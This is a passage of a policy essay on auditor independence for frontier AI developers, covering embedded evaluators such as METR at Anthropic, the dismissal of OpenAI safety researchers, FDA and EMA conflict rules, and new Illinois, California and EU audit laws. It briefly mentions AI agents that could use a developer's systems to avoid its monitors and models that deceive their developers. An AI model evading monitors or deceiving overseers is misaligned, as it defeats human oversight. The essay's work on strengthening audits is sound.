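Staggered changes would preserve more knowledge. Suppose a developer hosts six evaluators, and two leave and are replaced every six months. Each evaluator would stay for 18 months, and four experienced people would remain at every change. The newcomers could begin by retesting a conclusion their predecessors reached. This would require four replacements a year for one developer and 20 for five. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Evaluators could move from one developer to the next, but developers already worry that evaluators will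 carry secrets to rivals.

If there aren't enough people to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who aren't embedded review the findings periodically. This is cheaper than rotation and should be routine anyway, but it is weaker because a reviewer at headquarters can question what the embedded team wrote but can't know what the team has stopped noticing.

### Resident bank examiners

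Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps examiners on site at those with more than $500 billion in assets.

The comparison makes the AI arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home. The law entitles examiners to examine the bank thoroughly and question its officers under oath. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. But METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential.

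Closer supervision seems to make banks safer. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size that got less attention because their districts had larger banks. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans, with no loss of profit or growth. The study measured how much supervision banks received, not whether examiners worked inside them.

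Yet legal powers haven't kept examiners from growing too close to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report described staff who were afraid to speak up and examiners who deferred to banks. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks on site, the length of METR's whole pilot at Anthropic.

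Two years later, the New York Fed placed Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she says her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, citing her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover her complaint. The alleged pressure came from her own employer, not the bank. An embedded evaluator may similarly need protection from their own employer if it is anxious to keep its access to the developer.

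### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a developer also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on it too.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual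 property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account on October 9. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their open letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. The full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI also agreed with the letter that developers must preserve the ability to monitor their models, and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

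Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and neither side has published the messages in dispute. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to a well-meaning non-profit. But the case can damage audits even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because its remaining employees don't know which conversations are safe. Balesni said some former colleagues feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

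### Private conversations and the right to publish

Under its contract with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless Apollo can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or misunderstanding, but it can expose the employee. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, and no log confirms it. Apollo then has to ask OpenAI to attest to it, which reveals that someone mentioned it. If only a few approved employees know about the monitor, OpenAI can probably guess who it was.

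Company laptops are a reasonable way to stop model secrets from leaving the building, but they raise a similar difficulty because a developer that controls the laptop may be able to read the evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow as one way to handle notes. An outside lawyer could hold the notes of confidential interviews so that the evaluator doesn't take them away and management doesn't see them.

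The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The dismissals suggest some additions:

- The developer states in writing what employees may tell the auditor, before anyone talks.
- Any employee can approach the auditor without telling a manager.
- If the developer wants to discipline someone over a conversation with the auditor, a board committee reviews the case first.
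- The auditor may report that it lost an important contact during the audit.

Written rules would also help the developer. If OpenAI had published its policy on talking to METR, it could have pointed to the rule it believed the researchers broke without revealing the secret.

Auditors who can't publish their findings are doing private consulting, however good their access is. METR's publication terms at Anthropic are the best available template. A deadline for the developer's review would improve them, since a finding about a model is of little use once the company has replaced that model.

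### California's recommendations

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether the law should require independent auditors on site at frontier developers. One option was to embed a state-designated AI auditor, called an independent verification organisation, in each laboratory, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

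The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, calls for mandatory oversight. Licensed verifiers would carry out ongoing assessments with sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists proposals that extend verification to every stage of training, development and deployment. It doesn't specify whether verifiers must work on site, but they probably couldn't follow a training run properly from outside.

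Under the voluntary contracts, METR can complain about a redaction at Anthropic, but nobody outside the two organisations can check whether the complaint is fair. Sending unredacted findings to a state regulator would solve this problem, because an official could compare the two versions. The state would then have to protect those findings as carefully as the developer does.

The report also recommends that California be able to revoke the licence of a verifier that isn't independent enough, and that it consider assigning evaluations itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

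None of this is law yet. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. The report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would help people in the position of Korbak and Balesni and might cover Accenture's staff at Anthropic. METR's researchers at Anthropic may not count as contractors because the company doesn't pay them, so a bill should name embedded evaluators.

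## What can be done when most qualified experts have a conflict?

California's proposed verifiers would need expert staff, and many of the people who understand frontier developers best have worked for one, advised one or bought shares in one they still own. Enforcing every safeguard strictly could exclude most of them. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar shortage for decades, mainly by letting some conflicted experts do part of the work.

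### How small is the pool?

Nobody seems to keep a count of the people who could audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want developers, donors, investors and insurers to pay for such a count, with public updates at least every quarter. METR has fewer than 50 staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical people. With the smaller evaluators included, the total is probably a few hundred, and only some of them could lead an audit. METR placed six people, about an eighth of its staff, at Anthropic.

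The shortage already affects the work. Charnock and colleagues report that the incident investigated at OpenAI in the summer was so large that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Compulsory audits would need many more people. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk industries and estimated that a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They call this a rough first estimate.

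Suppose 100 people have the skills to audit Developer A. Of these, 40 own its shares, 25 worked there recently, and 20 have advised it. If any one of these ties disqualifies a person, the number still eligible depends on how much the three groups overlap.

| Overlap between the groups | People left |
|---|---|
| Every recent employee and adviser also owns shares | 60 |
| The three ties are unrelated (100 × 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.80) | 36 |
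| Nobody has more than one tie | 15 |

Former employees usually own shares, while outside advisers often don't, so the answer would probably lie between 36 and 60. Even then, the auditor may be unable to find a particular specialist. If only five people can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and each has a 36% chance of being free of ties, there is an 11% chance that none can take part. If the audit needs four such specialisms, there is a 37% chance that at least one has no eligible expert.

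Selling shares would help most. If 30 of the 40 shareholders could sell before the audit, the middle figure would rise from 36 to 54.

### Waivers at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. The committees often vote, but the agency makes the final decision. Federal law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child.

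When FDA finds that an advisory committee member has a conflict, it can exclude the member or grant a waiver. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, FDA can grant a waiver if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work. FDA must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver, in most cases at least 15 days before the meeting.

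In January 2025, for example, an FDA committee met to discuss an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. One member owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing companies. The FDA granted a waiver because it needed the member's expertise and the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property.

A separate kind of permission covers ties that might make a committee member look partial, such as a close relationship with someone at the company. FDA doesn't publish these permissions, because federal ethics rules generally keep them confidential. At 17 meetings of its opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, FDA granted one waiver and seven of these permissions, so the public could see only one of the eight exceptions. FDA also doesn't check members' declarations against other sources.

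Exceptions are concentrated in certain fields. From June 2018 to September 2024, FDA granted 51 waivers to members of its other drug committees, including 24 to members of the committee on cancer drugs. That committee had 57 recusals, so even there FDA lost conflicted experts more often than it granted them waivers.

### The cap of 2007

In 2007 Congress capped the share of places at meetings that could go to members with waivers. The cap for fiscal year 2008 was 95% of the 2007 share. That percentage then fell by five points a year, reaching 75% in 2012. If members with waivers had filled 20% of the places in 2007, the cap would have fallen from 19% in 2008 to 15% in 2012.

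Congress lifted the cap in 2012. Up to 24% of committee seats had been vacant that year, according to *Conflict of Interest Reform* in Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* reported that vacancies had fallen to a record low of 14% by the end of the next fiscal year.

The cap may not have caused the vacancies, since they reached 28% in 2024, long after it had ended. FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* reports that FDA contacted 762 people about attending meetings that year. Potential conflicts kept 49 of them away, and other reasons kept away 264. These numbers probably understate the effect of the conflict rules, because FDA tries to recruit experts with few conflicts. Still, an AI evaluator that can't fill a post should check whether the pay, the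 workload or the security clearance is deterring people before it blames the conflict rules.

### Did conflicted members vote differently?

A 2006 study found that more than a quarter of the FDA's committee members had financial ties to industry. But excluding them from the votes would not have changed the result at any of the 221 meetings the researchers reviewed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

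That is less reassuring for AI audits. FDA's meetings in 2024 had about 14 participants on average, so the others could easily outvote one biased member. An AI audit may have only one person who understands how a developer's monitoring works, so no other expert could outvote her if she were biased.

Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 individual votes from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, members with ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour. The odds were nearly five times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's. If members without ties voted in favour 60% of the time, for example, these ratios would imply about 69% for members with ties only to the company and 88% for those on its advisory board.

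Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. This may be because their interests cancel out, or because companies all want to consult the same leading experts. The result for advisory boards also doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's vote, since a company may choose advisers who already like its drug. For AI, these findings suggest that an expert who has advised only OpenAI is a greater concern in an audit of OpenAI than one who has also advised Google and Anthropic.

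*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) gives the best evidence against strict exclusion. Conflicts were weakly linked to votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition, but conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval under a broader one. Expertise explained votes better than conflicts did. After the 2007 law, the committees' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have wanted. The committees may have become more lenient because they lost people who could spot a weak application, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

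Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether financial conflicts affect committee members' votes. But among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, those with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of supporting the drug. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it, and drug companies sometimes pay for their travel. An AI auditor should therefore also ask about the ties of outsiders it consults, because a former engineer who explains the developer's systems may influence the audit as much as a member of the team.

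### Europe's graded restrictions

The European Medicines Agency sets different restrictions depending on the interest, its age and the expert's role. Its *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) distinguishes having an interest from having a conflict, because the activities that create interests also give experts their knowledge. Savings in diversified, independently managed funds don't count as interests.

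The current version took effect in May 2025. The table shows its main restrictions for experts with ties to drug companies, based on a presentation by EMA (2025).

| Interest | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company | No work for EMA | No work on that company's products |
| Shares in the company | No work for EMA | No restriction |
| Running a clinical trial for the company | No work on that drug or others for the same condition | No work on that drug |
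| Close relative's job or shares | No work on that company's products | No restriction |
| Company grant to the expert's institution | May not lead the assessment of that company's products | No restriction |

People in senior roles face stricter rules. An expert who worked for a drug company or held shares in one in the past three years can't become a committee chair. An expert with a recent interest in a drug can't lead the assessment of that drug or any other for the same condition.

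An AI version of EMA's rules could replace drugs with subjects such as monitoring or biological risk. Someone who recently left OpenAI would stay out of its audits for a while, someone who had advised it on a single test would stay out of work on that test, and someone who had sold her shares could start immediately. EMA's rule on the same condition would be harder to copy. Under it, an expert who was advising OpenAI on monitoring would also have to stay out of audits of monitoring at Google and Anthropic. She does have an interest in how OpenAI's rivals do, but with so few developers, the rule could leave her with nothing to audit in her own field.

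Other critics worry that EMA's grading could exclude too many people. EFPIA, the European drug companies' federation, warned that a strict reading of the rules could worsen staff shortages as research becomes more specialised, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. Drug companies gain if experts who work with them can also advise the regulator. But a patients' federation, EFA (2025), has a similar worry about patients, who are few and could be excluded just because they once told a company what they needed.

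### Letting conflicted experts do part of the work

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee of the developer who can't lead an audit could join it as a subcontractor with a very specific technical task. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Developer A records everything its AI agents do. An engineer who left the company four months ago could show where it stores the records and write the code to search them. A colleague with no ties to the company would choose which weeks to search and judge the results.

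The engineer could still leave out a set of records that would embarrass her friends. To guard against this, the auditor could have an agent do something harmless but unusual and see whether her search finds it. Conflicted experts are best suited to narrow tasks whose results someone else can check this way, and deciding whether the monitoring is good enough is not one of them. The engineer may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, which the developer would have to release her from before she could help.

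Recusal from a topic is better for people whose tie affects only part of the audit. An expert who designed a developer's test for hacking ability could stay out of the chapter on that test and assess the developer's security against theft instead. She would also have to stay out of discussions of the test, since her arguments may influence the decision as much as her vote would. The European Medicines Agency used to let some restricted experts join discussions but not the final decision, and stopped after two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

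When the auditor needs a conflicted expert's judgment, a second reviewer without ties can examine the same evidence. The reviewer should write down her conclusion before seeing the expert's, so that the expert's confidence doesn't sway her. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often auditors given the same evidence agree, and these reviews would provide the data. A less specialized reviewer can still see when a conclusion goes further than the evidence, but she may not notice that the expert never collected important evidence.

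If every qualified reviewer has ties to some developer, a reviewer with ties to a rival of the audited developer is better than none. She might be too harsh, but the auditor would hear her objections and could publish any disagreement that remained.

Each of these exceptions needs a waiver, and the public should be able to read it before the work begins. It should state:

- the type and rough size of the interest;
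- the task, and which people without ties the auditor asked first;
- who will check the work;
- the date the waiver ends, which should be no later than the end of the audit.

FDA's waivers describe the expert's interest and the reasons for the exception. It would be useful to also name the other experts considered, because an outsider can't easily check a claim that nobody else could do the work. Someone outside the audit team should decide whether to grant a waiver, since a lead auditor with a deadline will nearly always think the expert is indispensable.

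### The lead who signs for someone else

All of this depends on the lead auditor controlling the audit, rather than just putting their name to a conflicted subcontractor's work. Brundage and colleagues want leads to sign their findings partly because of this risk. They point out that it exists with or without conflict rules, so it isn't a decisive objection to the rules.

Conflict-of-interest rules give evaluators a motive to conceal who leads an audit. If an evaluator's best expert owns shares in the developer, it may put a respectable colleague's name on the report while the expert still leads the work. Without the rules, the evaluator would let him lead openly.

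Counting hours is a useful but insufficient check. If a subcontractor works 600 hours of a 1,000-hour audit and the lead works 40, the subcontractor is clearly running it. But a subcontractor who works only 20 hours may also control the outcome if those hours are spent deciding which systems the team should test. The auditor should record who chose the tests, who wrote the first draft of each conclusion, and whether the lead ever overruled the subcontractor.

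A better test is to have the lead defend the conclusions to an outside reviewer without the conflicted subcontractor in the room. She should be able to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, what would have changed her mind and how she checked the subcontractor's contribution, even if she doesn't know every detail of the code. If she can't, she should say in the report which conclusion depends on his word, or leave that conclusion out. The subcontractor should also sign his own part and disclose his tie to the developer next to his name.

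### Strict now, or strict later?

Some people fear that strict rules now would leave only unqualified auditors. Cooper and Golec's results support this concern, as does the flaw that METR found in March with inside access to Anthropic. An auditor who doesn't understand a developer's systems may approve them in good faith, which is no safer than a false assurance from a biased auditor. The developer might even prefer an auditor who asks easy questions.

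Others fear that exceptions made early will become permanent. An evaluator that can use conflicted experts has little reason to train replacements, and once it depends on the conflicted experts, it will lobby to keep the exception. The FDA's cap on waivers lasted only five years, but the waivers continued. In 2019, the agency also withdrew its guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts, intending to update it. By March 2026, it had not published a replacement, more than 13 years after a law required such guidance. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group, wants the FDA to stop giving waivers to voting members, with rare exceptions.

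FDA's later record is more encouraging. From 2015 to 2024, long after Congress had lifted the cap, waivers stayed below 4% of participants every year. FDA granted 12 in 2024, down from 23 the year before. So exceptions can stay rare without a numerical limit. But FDA starts from a ban backed by criminal law, decides on each waiver separately, and has to report the total to Congress every year. AI evaluators that write their own conflict policies have none of these constraints, so their exceptions are more likely to become common. FDA's unpublished permissions may also have replaced some waivers, which the published totals wouldn't show.

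Exceptions are easiest to justify for specialists, because an audit may need one particular person's knowledge. They are much harder to justify for lead auditors, because an audit needs only one lead, who can consult conflicted specialists for the details. A sensible compromise would allow no exceptions for leads and a limited number for everyone else, with the limit falling on fixed dates as it did under the 2007 law. For example, people with waivers could make up to 40% of a team in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 20% in 2029.

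The dates matter more than the percentages. If a rule allowed exceptions "until enough independent experts are available", they would probably never end, because the evaluators who benefit from the exceptions would be the main source of information on whether there were enough experts. With a fixed end date, a regulator could still extend the exceptions if the shortage continued, but it would have to do so openly and explain what had gone wrong with training.

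### Can training solve the problem?

Brundage and colleagues see universities as the most promising source of new auditors. Graduate students, postdocs and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the extra income. The paper proposes extra training for them, and certificates for general auditing and for specialisms such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could do limited technical work under supervision and learn on the job.

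Academics can have conflicts too. Some receive research grants or free model access from developers, and many students hope to work for a developer. EMA's rule on grants would be a reasonable one to follow, because it stops experts from leading assessments of a company that funds their research but lets them do other work.

Security firms could help sooner. Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their computer systems and find weaknesses, so this market is far more developed than the one for AI evaluation. These testers could check how well a developer protects its models from theft, which would free AI specialists for questions only they can answer. But the testers would need training to judge whether a model is deceiving its developer, and a firm that already sells the developer security services would have a different conflict of interest.

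*This calculation is hypothetical.* Suppose the pool starts with the 36 people who had no ties to Developer A, and 30 more are trained each year. If 20% of the pool leaves or acquires a conflict each year, before the new recruits arrive, it grows to about 92 people after three years. If 50% does, it reaches only 57. Keeping people matters as much as training them, so some of the money for courses might do more good if spent on salaries.

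Fear of lawsuits may also keep qualified people from becoming auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and that auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Auditors might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where independent review is most valuable. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as it doesn't leave victims of an accident with nobody to sue.

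Even a large training programme can't quickly teach what people learn only inside a developer. A new graduate can learn to test a model in months, but won't know which of the company's systems an agent could use to avoid its monitors. Embedded evaluators are beginning to acquire this knowledge without becoming employees or receiving shares. If each of them takes a less experienced colleague along, some of the leading experts on these developers could eventually be people who never worked for them.

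## What do current laws and standards require?

Most of the rules for auditors of frontier AI are new or have yet to take effect. Illinois will require audits from 2028. California has set independence rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The European Union has a brief independence test for evaluators of general-purpose models and a fuller one for auditors of large online platforms. Each of these texts omits safeguards that have applied to financial auditors for decades.

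### Illinois bans stakes in both directions

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which requires frontier AI developers to hire an auditor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California's and New York's earlier frontier AI laws, which have no such requirement. Advocates had wanted one in those laws too, but it was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

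SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and its revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first meets these criteria, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and made the other disclosures the law requires. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but doesn't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe.

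Under the law, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. The first rule also applies when a developer invests in its auditor. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it reportedly considered doing, Goodfire could not have audited it.

The law doesn't define "financial interest". It doesn't distinguish direct from indirect stakes, set a threshold, or exempt diversified funds. An evaluator that keeps its reserves in a Nasdaq-100 fund will own a small stake in Anthropic after December 21 and, if the law is read literally, could not audit Anthropic. Affiliates' revenue also counts toward whether a developer needs an audit, but the ban on financial interests mentions only the developer and the auditor. It is therefore unclear whether shares in Alphabet would bar an auditor from auditing Google,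 or whether a stake held by Accenture would disqualify Faculty.

The treatment of the auditor's staff matters more. The ban applies to the "third party" that the developer hires, which will nearly always be an organisation. A separate clause requires the audit report to list any conflicts of the people who worked on it, which suggests that the law permits some. The most natural reading is that the auditing organisation can't own shares in the developer but its employees can. If so, a lead auditor with $4 million in the developer's stock could sign the audit, which Brundage and colleagues would prohibit. A court might be stricter, because the law also calls for an "independent" audit in line with "generally accepted auditing standards", and the accountants' standards restrict individuals as well as firms.

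Illinois does better on disclosure. The audit report must name everyone involved in the audit, explain how the auditor manages conflicts, list any existing conflicts and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must generally describe what it removed and why. An auditor's shareholding is unlikely to be the developer's trade secret, so it should normally appear in the published copy. Personal ties might not, because the law doesn't define a conflict of interest either, and an auditor could decide that living with one of the developer's employees doesn't count.

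From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a separate disclosure statement with the state, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5% or more. Officials could compare that list with the auditor's donors and investors to check for conflicts the auditor overlooked.

The audit clause sets no cooling-off period and does not limit the other services an evaluator can provide to the developer. Unless the clause's reference to accepted auditing standards supplies these restrictions, an evaluator could draft a developer's safety framework in 2027 and audit compliance with it in 2028, and its lead auditor could sign the report and start work at the developer the next day.

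SB 315 requires a developer to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. No voluntary contract can guarantee this access. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. If an auditor writes a critical report one year, the developer can't lawfully respond by withholding necessary documents during the next year's audit, but it can hire a different auditor.

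### California's registry and its general test

California's governor signed the state's two auditor laws on September 9. The laws regulate who may do audits and how. SB 813 expressly doesn't require developers to undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline "California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments" is misleading.

From January 1, 2029, California's AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". The enacted text published by CalMatters defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Anthropic follows its safety framework would probably be covered, because SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks. A test of whether a model can write malware might not be, and much of what evaluators do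 today could fall outside the law.

A registered auditor must decline an audit if its financial, business, employment or other ties to the company could reasonably be expected to bias it. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie. This test is broader than the Illinois ban because it includes business partnerships and could include a close friendship. It is also easier to dispute, since an auditor who owns a few thousand dollars of the developer's stock can claim that the stake is too small to affect her judgment. The SEC avoids such disputes by combining a general test with a long list of specific bans, whereas California's list is short.

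That list includes the rules on job talks and former employees that remained after legislators dropped the bill's longer hiring ban. It also includes a good rule on self-review, which bars an auditor from evaluating any system, process, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. An evaluator that built a developer's test for biological risks could not audit that test, and a firm that runs the developer's monitoring software could not audit the monitoring. But the rule doesn't stop an auditor from selling services that the audit won't examine, such as staff training. Only the general test applies to those services.

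Both states also expect auditors to give advice. In Illinois, a report that finds material deviations must include any recommendations for improvement. In California, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate. The international standard for certifiers forbids such specific advice because the auditor may later have to judge the result. Suggesting a measure probably doesn't amount to designing it under AB 1405, so the same auditor could return a year later to assess its own suggestion. It would be a sensible precaution to have a separate team run new attacks, as described earlier for repaired safeguards.

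AB 1405 does not explicitly ban contingent fees. Its general test probably covers them, because a fee that doubled after a clean report would be hard to defend as reasonable compensation, but an explicit ban would have removed the doubt.

Disclosure is the weakest part of California's law, AB 1405. Auditors that register must provide their name and contact details, their certifications, the laws under which they conduct audits, their standard procedures and a description of themselves of up to 500 words. They don't have to identify their owners, funders or largest clients. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or require the auditor to list conflicts of interest in it.

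Licensed accountants are exempt from all of these independence standards, not only the rules on jobs, if they follow their profession's own standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. That code is stricter on shares, since it bars people on an engagement from having any direct financial interest in the client. A partner at an accounting firm with one share in Anthropic would have to sell it, while a researcher at METR with one share could argue that it didn't matter. The weakness of the exemption is that the profession wrote its code without frontier AI in mind. For example, the code has no particular rule about an auditor that relies on the developer for free use of its models.

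### Auditors that California designates

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. An auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation, or IVO. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must at least consider whether the applicant:

- manages conflicts of interest and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment;
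- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses;
- is free from that company's control when it reaches conclusions.

An IVO may charge a company reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the results.

The wording on operational dependence could disqualify evaluators that refuse fees. METR couldn't have investigated the Hugging Face attack without free access to OpenAI's models. If free access counts as operational dependence, hardly any evaluator of frontier models could qualify. The agency could solve this by counting access that the auditor uses for other research but not access it uses for the audit.

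Each year, an IVO must tell the agency and the legislature about changes to its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. These reports are the closest thing to a conflict register in either state. The first is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so an IVO that California designated in the summer of 2027 would not report until the summer of 2028. Because the reports cover only changes, they could omit a donor who had supported the organisation from the beginning. The IVO's application should disclose such a donor, but the law doesn't require the agency to publish applications.

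Developers will help write the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know what an auditor would need to see, and rivals may object to some criteria that favor one another. But developers have much the same interests on other points, such as how much an auditor may publish or how hard it should be to replace one. The agency could reduce the risk that the criteria serve those shared interests by publishing its drafts before and after the working groups comment on them.

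According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for the audits themselves, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The enacted version has no commission, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

SB 813 also gives developers a reason to buy voluntary audits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit done under a standard identified by the agency is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. A developer that wants evidence for a future trial would want the audit to be both credible and favourable.

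### Which California dates apply?

The two laws originally gave the agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for IVOs and until January 1, 2029, to open the registry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued nine days after signing the laws, moved the deadlines to May 1, 2027, for the criteria and December 1, 2027, for the registry. The law-firm article on Mondaq gives the registry's deadline as May 1 in one passage and December 1 in another.

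The order doesn't mention the ban on unregistered audits, so the ban still begins on the date in the statute. The timetable below also includes Illinois.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Illinois starts to require disclosure statements from large frontier developers |
| May 1, 2027 | California's deadline for publishing criteria for IVOs |
| December 1, 2027 | California's deadline for opening its auditor registry |
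| January 1, 2028 | Illinois starts to require yearly audits |
| January 1, 2029 | California bans covered audits by unregistered auditors |

California's auditor registry opens 13 months before the ban on audits by unregistered auditors takes effect in 2029. AB 1405's independence standards apply to registered auditors, so until then an auditor can avoid them by not registering. A developer that wants its audits to be believed before 2029 should choose a registered auditor.

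If the agency meets its deadline and designates organisations quickly, auditors whose independence California has already reviewed could be available when Illinois audits begin. SB 315 does not require developers to choose one of them.

### The European Union's two models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

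The European Code treats outside evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer doesn't control their conclusions. California's SB 813 has nearly the same wording but omits financial dependence and expressly allows fees at market rates. The Code is therefore stricter on paper, and an evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying as independent under it. But the Code gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether 15% of an evaluator's income would be too much. It also has no specific rules on employees' shares, waiting periods or other services.

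A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases: if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that fails to appoint evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks.

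The second exception accounts for the shortage of experts, but a developer could abuse it. If the developer offers a low fee and four days of access, and demands a veto over publication, good evaluators may decline, and the developer can then report that none were available. The EU's AI Office should ask for the terms the developer offered as well as the list of organisations that refused them.

**Article 37 of the Digital Services Act** is a better model for auditor independence, although it covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, not frontier models. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The article bans conflicts of interest in general and adds several specific rules:

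- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to selling none in the 12 months after it.
- The same organisation may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The audit report must include a declaration of interests.

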